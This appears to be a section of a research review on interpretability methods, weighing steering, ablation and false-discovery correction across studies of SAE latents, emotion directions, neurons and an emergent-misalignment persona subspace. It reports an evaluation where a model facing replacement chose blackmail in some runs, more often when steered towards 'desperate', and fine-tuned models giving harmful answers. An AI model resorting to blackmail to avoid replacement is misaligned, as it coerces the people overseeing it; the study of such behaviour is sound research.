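A latent can have a strong effect that its label does not predict. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B whose top-activating texts contain disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons with humans. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to introspective questions included such a disclaimer. When the researchers subtracted 200 times the latent's direction, the share fell to 61%, as the label suggests. But the model also referred to itself as "we" in every answer, up from 6%. The text was as varied as normal, so the model had not simply broken down.

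The researchers conclude that the label describes when the latent is active but misses part of its effect. The experiment used only 36 answers per setting, and the push was about a quarter as long as a typical activation vector. SAE activations are never negative, so subtracting the direction where the latent was inactive put the model in a state that the latent cannot produce. The result is strong evidence against using the label to predict steering, but weaker evidence about the latent's normal role.

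A second case, in Qwen3-1.7B, contradicts the label more directly. Adding the direction of a latent labelled as an AI disclaimer should produce more disclaimers, but the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 88% to 34%, and the answers took on a contemplative voice instead. However, only 12 of the 96 answers met the researchers' standard for unrepetitive text, compared with 89 without steering. The researchers searched 50 latents in the same model and found no other convincing case, and they give no estimate of how often labels fail this way.

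### Redundancy as an objection to ablation

A defender of the failed labels could reply that ablation misses real features when other parts of the network do the same job. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the predicted word's logit with how far the logit fell when they removed the layer. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributed 10 units would lower the logit by only about 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of compensation for individual attention heads in several models on ordinary text, though the amount varied a lot.

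It may look as if a backup switches on, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. In four models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for judging a statement true or false. They varied this signal in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) to its opposite (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

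E(λ) = a + γλ,

and in 52 of these γ was negative. Those directions were already working against the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removed the opposition to it. If a signal adds 4 units and the opposition subtracts 1.5, ablation lowers the output by 2.5. That is the correct net effect, but it understates the signal's direct contribution.

The compensation is partial in both accounts, so a sensitive test should still detect an effect. Compensation is a more plausible explanation for an ablation that shows no effect when the test is noisy or the latent's effect is small. The evidence for compensation comes from layers, attention heads and neurons, and it may not apply to SAE latents to the same degree.

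SAE training can also create redundancy by dividing one concept among several latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes latents with similar directions that fire in different contexts, for example when a text mentions a colour in a particular grammatical role. If ten such latents each fire on a tenth of the mentions, ablating one affects only that tenth, so the average effect is small even though the network relies on the concept at every mention.

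If ablating a latent has little effect on an output, that is evidence against the claim that the model needs the latent for that output. It is not evidence against the weaker claim that the latent's activation predicts the concept. The network might still use the latent if other latents carry the same information, but this explanation has to be testable, or no experiment could count against a claim that the network uses a feature. If it is correct, removing all the redundant latents together should have a large effect.

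Joint ablation sometimes confirms this prediction. In one test in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine selected latents together lowered accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating equally active random sets left it at 93.6% on average. This shows that the selected set affects accuracy, but doesn't establish that every latent in it contributes.

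*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compares single and joint removal more directly. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B away from any one of three latents left its recipes and repair instructions intact. Pushing it away from all three at once made it fill 7 of 72 answers with meaningless placeholder codes. Pushes of the same length away from five other sets of three latents produced no such codes in 360 answers, so the effect was specific to those three. However, the joint push was nearly twice as long as each single push. In a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-8B with matched lengths, pushing away from one latent damaged the text about as much as pushing away from three.

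## Published findings under false discovery control

Four prominent findings show how much correcting for multiple tests would change. They differ widely in how many candidates the researchers searched and in what they compared the best ones with. A correction would likely remove weak entries from long lists and hardly affect a few very large effects, but it would not fix a badly chosen null. The corrected thresholds and adjusted p-values for these findings are new calculations from published figures, not results from the papers.

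### Named latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic ran the longest search. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (first published in May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their best-known latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of the bridge.

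"Scaling Monosemanticity" measured the specificity of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet by having a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a latent's label fitted the text where it fired. Strong activations nearly always fitted the label, and weak ones fitted less well. The paper also reports that fixing the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value made Sonnet describe itself as the bridge.

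About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired, which leaves roughly 11.7 million candidates. If a researcher tested each for a relationship to the bridge at p < 0.05, about 590,000 would pass by chance. Bonferroni's correction lowers the threshold to about four in a billion.

The bridge latent would pass even that threshold on very little evidence. Suppose one passage in 100,000 mentions the bridge. If the latent were unrelated to the bridge, the probability that two independent passages on which it fires both mention the bridge would be one in ten billion. Two such new passages would be enough, even after counting every working latent in the dictionary.

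The random-network null is also unlikely to explain this latent. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomized networks mostly follow single tokens, and the bridge's English name shares no tokens with its Japanese name or with a photograph. This is strong but indirect evidence, because they tested Pythia models, not Claude. The steering result doesn't need an elaborate null either, since a random push would almost never make a model claim to be a particular bridge. However, a push of ten times the maximum puts the model in a state it does not reach on its own, so the result is little evidence of how Claude normally uses the latent.

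The more abstract labels are less well supported. Templeton and colleagues also described latents for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, and cautioned that knowing about lies is different from lying. A latent might fire on 60% of passages in which the model deceives someone and on 60% of passages in which it only discusses deception. Its association with deception would have a tiny p-value when tested against ordinary text. But the Bayes factor between deceiving and discussing deception would be 1, so the latent's firing would give no information about which was happening.

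Templeton and colleagues do not say how many latents they looked at before choosing the ones they describe, so their examples cannot show what share of the dictionary is equally convincing. They also compared random samples of latents and the model's neurons, and found the latents easier to interpret on average. That average is weaker evidence than the bridge latent, because SAEs trained on randomized networks also get high average scores. A dictionary with some excellent latents can also miss most of what it is meant to find, as three of the four SAE designs did in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

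### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied a later model, starting from a fixed list of 171 emotion words. To build a direction for each word, they averaged the activations over stories in which a character feels that emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed the main axes along which neutral texts vary. Khan and colleagues' valence direction changed greatly after the same kind of cleaning.

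*Do All Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, used 171,000 stories, ten for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Stories on the same topic resemble one another, so a label-shuffled null should shuffle emotion labels only within each topic. Otherwise the null directions would also reflect differences between topics, which the balanced design keeps out of the real directions.

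In one control, Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reported taking. The projection on the "afraid" direction rose as the dose became dangerous. Emotional vocabulary cannot explain the rise, but the direction could still represent danger rather than fear.

Steering had large effects on behaviour. In one test, the model plays an office assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers a secret it could use for blackmail. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%.

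Correcting for 171 directions lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00029, which raises the required difference from 2.0 to 3.6 standard errors. A rise from 22% to 72% meets that requirement with about 27 runs per condition. Even if the researchers had also tried three behaviours and five strengths for each emotion, making 2,565 tests, about 37 runs per condition would be enough.

A small effect is much more sensitive to the correction. A rise from 22% to 27% needs about 570 runs per condition to reach the uncorrected threshold and about 1,940 to reach the threshold corrected for 171 tests. The correction would therefore keep "desperate" but remove many entries from a long table of emotions with effects of a few percentage points.

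These calculations treat the runs as the random sample, so they test whether steering with this direction changed the behaviour, not whether the direction is unusual. To test that, the null draws have to be other directions, preferably with the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. The directions for the other emotions could provide a rough comparison. If the researchers had named "desperate" in advance and it had the largest effect of all 171, its rank would give p = 1/171, or about 0.006. If they had picked it because its effect was the largest, its rank would not be evidence that the direction is unusual.

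The "desperate" and "calm" directions have opposite effects, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would cause blackmail. But this result does not separate desperation from the circumstances that usually accompany it. Stories about desperate people tend to involve deadlines, threats and a single way out, so a direction for "no other options" might have the same effect. A direct test would use stories in which a character is cornered but calm, and others in which a character despairs with nothing to gain by acting.

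### Single neurons as understandable units

Interpretability researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed too confusing to study. In late 2026, several groups disputed that view of neurons, based on work with a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. These blocks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron individually, so the architecture gives the neuron axes a special role that the axes of the residual stream don't have.

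In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and does not give a sample size with these percentages. He also warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing, and he does not think the exact number matters much.

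Even a random sample of 100 poles would put the share between about 83% and 94%, so sampling error is a minor concern. The larger problem is that Cammarata gives the 90% without the share of rotated axes that the same auditors would say have one main job.

Suppose that a share f of the poles really have one job and that the auditors always recognize it. Suppose also that the remaining poles are no more meaningful than rotated axes, and that the auditors see one job in a share r of those. The observed share is then

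0.90 = f + (1 − f)r, so f = (0.90 − r)/(1 − r).

| Rotated axes judged to have one job (r) | Poles that really have one job (f) | False discoveries among the 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 20% | 88% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 11% |
| 80% | 50% | 44% |

The auditors failed to find a pattern in 2 to 4% of poles. This share does not estimate the error rate, because a false discovery is a pattern they found but should not have.

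Cammarata's account of how neurons develop makes the comparison with rotated axes more important. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and counts such patterns as related. This may describe neuron development well, but an auditor who accepts chains of association can also connect the top texts of a random direction. A fair audit would mix neurons with rotated axes without telling the auditor which is which.

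In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. A judge model used their neuron descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. When they replaced a switched-off neuron with values simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

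Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but not in the section that evaluates the descriptions. To interpret the 95%, readers need the same score for descriptions of random directions. The random directions would need the same cutoffs as the neurons, because the paper concentrates on a neuron's strongest activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

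*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early comparison of methods on the forum LessWrong, scored neurons, random directions, principal components and learned sparse features with one automated method. An unequal cutoff could have explained the learned features' better scores, because they had a built-in threshold that removed weak activations. They still did better than neurons and random directions after the researchers removed the threshold. Of the 2,048 principal components, only about the first 30 were highly interpretable, and the rest did not noticeably outperform neurons.

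Random rotation provides an easily calculated null for the claim that neurons are sparse. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 active expert neurons for each token in each layer, about 7.8%, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If we rotate the 4,096 values at random, they behave like draws from a normal distribution, and the largest 320 hold about 38% of the squared length. Discarding the other 62% in every layer would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9%. The sparsity is therefore very likely specific to the neuron axes, and the rotated version would be easy to run.

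A small percentage can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, they left intact the shared expert, a block that processes every token. When it is counted, the share under their rule is about 18%.

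inneratom-ai also ran a useful null for selectivity. In mixture-of-experts models, each neuron sees only the tokens that the router sends it, so it may look selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, an ordinary clustering method in place of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity there came from the sorting. Nobody has yet reported this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of Cammarata's 90%.

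Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John, so its role is easier to see from its output than from its inputs.

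A random direction could also have a very low rate of double meanings, because most of its contributions might have no recognizable meaning. Interpreting the 1% therefore also requires the share of contributions that express exactly one concept, for both neurons and random directions. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and found that those involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. The natural comparison for that result would be a random set of equally active neurons.

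Comparing neurons with learned features cannot replace these nulls. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that neurons, split by sign, are about as interpretable as the features of a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to imitate an MLP block. Many transcoder features closely match single neurons. The rest vary between training seeds but include many additional interpretable concepts. These results are good evidence that researchers who choose transcoders for their interpretability scores gain less than they thought, but they do not show that neurons or transcoder features score better than random directions would.

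The choice of text is another open issue. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts when a neuron fires in ordinary text may fail in such situations, much as the patterns Bolukbasi and colleagues saw in BERT's neurons changed with the dataset.

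### A persona subspace and its nulls

The fourth finding comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study that fixed several of its comparisons in advance. When a finished model is trained further (fine-tuned) on insecure code or bad medical advice, it can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper argues that this training uses a representation of the speaker's character that the model already had.

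To find it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the researcher had the model write an answer and then read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer's words are identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. Twelve variants of this contrast gave a four-dimensional subspace in each of four domains, such as code and sports.

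The main geometric statistic, the share of one domain's subspace that lies within another's, averaged 0.513 across the six pairs of domains. The activations have 5,120 coordinates, so the isotropic null gives an expected share of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The paper reports that the observed share is 657 times the expected share.

Correcting for multiple tests could hardly change a ratio of 657, but the ratio depends on a null that is easy to beat. The share would be about 0.50 if two of the four axes were the same in every domain and the other two were unrelated, and two strong axes of variation that have nothing to do with character could produce that result. If the effective dimension were 40, the expected share would be roughly 4/40, or 0.10, and the ratio would fall to about five. Reblitz-Richardson measured an effective dimension of 39 in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B after standardizing its activations,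 but the value for these contrasts in the 14-billion-parameter model could be quite different.

Subspaces for writing style (such as formal against casual), the paper's rival concept, overlapped across domains by 0.801, about 1,025 times the isotropic value. This ratio is higher than the one for persona, so the ratio can't measure how convincing a persona subspace is. A more useful measure is how much of the shared persona subspace lies inside the shared style subspace. That share was 0.182, below the limit of 0.30 that the researcher had set in advance. It is still more than 100 times the value expected under the isotropic null, so the two subspaces are related, but most of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace.

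In a second test, the researcher calculated the first gradient update that fine-tuning on insecure code would make, and measured how much it would raise the probability of harmful answers to 75 groups of unrelated prompts. The researcher compared this with the update from the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure-code update would raise the probability more in 69% of the groups. A sign-flip test gave p of about 0.0001, the smallest value possible with 10,000 flips. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nearly 500 tests.

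The effect is still small, about 7% of what the two framings have in common. If we picked one prompt group from each framing at random, the insecure version would have the larger value only about 54% of the time.

The sign-flip test also doesn't account for accidental differences between the two training sets. All 75 groups share the same two updates, so any such difference affects every group in the same way. Random concept photographs create the same problem for TCAV. A stricter null would swap the two framings at random for each piece of code, recalculate both updates and repeat the comparison.

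Random directions would have been a very poor null for this test. The update from insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with the direction that favours harmful answers, against 0.0000029 for a random direction. But the update from harmless chat reached 0.0233, and the one from insecure code with its prompts and answers scrambled reached 0.0316. All three values are thousands of times larger than the random one, so only the comparison with the matched framing shows what the harmful intent adds.

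The paper also rejected networks with re-randomized weights as a null, because their gradients are orders of magnitude larger. Using cosines would remove the difference in size, but the null would still be weak, because a network that cannot process language cannot distinguish a dangerous purpose from an educational one.

The paper also established a null by experiment. Fine-tuning three models on different kinds of bad advice had shifted their activations in similar directions, with an index of 0.90 against a theoretical chance level of 0.014. That chance level is too low because the calculation first removes what the models have in common, which leaves related remainders even when nothing is shared. Matched random adapters (small sets of added weights) scored 0.11. Using this more realistic null reduces the ratio of the observed index to chance from 64 to 8, which doesn't change the conclusion.

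In intervention experiments, removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised the rate from 0% to 45.4% at the highest strength that kept the text coherent, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

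Each of these comparisons used a single random draw. With one draw, the Monte Carlo p-value cannot be lower than (1 + 0)/(1 + 1), or 0.5, however large the difference. Reaching p = 0.05 would take nineteen random subspaces, and the removal experiment would need another fine-tuning run for each. The effect is so large that more draws would probably confirm it. A greater concern is that the random subspace matched the real one in size but not in how much of the activations it carried. That kind of mismatch explained most of the difference in Khan and colleagues' ablation of emotion directions.

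The intervention also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0. The model may have lost the ability to play a reckless character, or even to represent characters in general. The paper acknowledges that its results cannot distinguish these explanations from the removal of something specific to misalignment.

### What correction changes

| Finding | Candidates | Main comparison | Largest effect | Needed for a corrected result (calculated) | Remaining rival explanation |
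|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named latents in Claude 3 Sonnet | About 11.7 million working latents in the largest SAE | Random samples of neurons | The model calls itself the Golden Gate Bridge | Two independent new passages about the bridge | For abstract labels, text that only discusses the concept |
| Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 emotions | The unsteered model and opposing emotions | Blackmail rises from 22% to 72% | About 27 runs per condition | Pressure and a lack of other options |
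| Single neurons | No count given with the 90% estimate | Random text for descriptions; random directions for computations | About 90% of poles have one main job | The share of rotated axes that get the same verdict | Generous judgements of what counts as one job |
| Persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B | Four domains and three kinds of contrast | Isotropic subspaces, matched framings and random adapters | Harmful answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | At least 19 random subspaces | Loss of the ability to represent a character |

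The persona paper reports enough p-values to try a correction on real results. Seven of its tests have p-values of 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.033, 0.15, 0.31 and 0.43. Without a correction, four are significant at 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the fourth is 4 × 0.05/7, or 0.029, so only the first three remain significant. The fourth tested whether preventing fine-tuning from changing certain weights reduces misalignment. Its result was already fragile, because the p-value rises to 0.052 when the paper counts groups of prompts instead of single items.

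Requiring a minimum effect size would rule out one of the three findings that survive correction for multiple tests. The researcher tested whether spreading bad data over four domains has more effect than the separate domains combined. The extra effect was 12.6 units, with p at the minimum of 0.0001, but the researcher had decided beforehand that anything below about 44 units would be too small to matter. The extra effect also changes sign, to −9.2, when the calculation includes changes in the probability of harmless answers.

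Controlling false discoveries would remove more findings from a longer list. Suppose that 20 of 171 emotion directions have strong effects on some behaviour and the other 151 have none. A researcher using p < 0.05 would report about 28 directions, seven or eight of them false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would keep the 20 real ones and about one false one.

That improvement requires p-values from a suitable null. If each direction is compared with the unsteered model, and steering with any vector of that strength changes the behaviour, all 171 directions will have tiny p-values once there are enough runs. The procedure will then keep all of them, including the 151 that have no more effect than a random vector.
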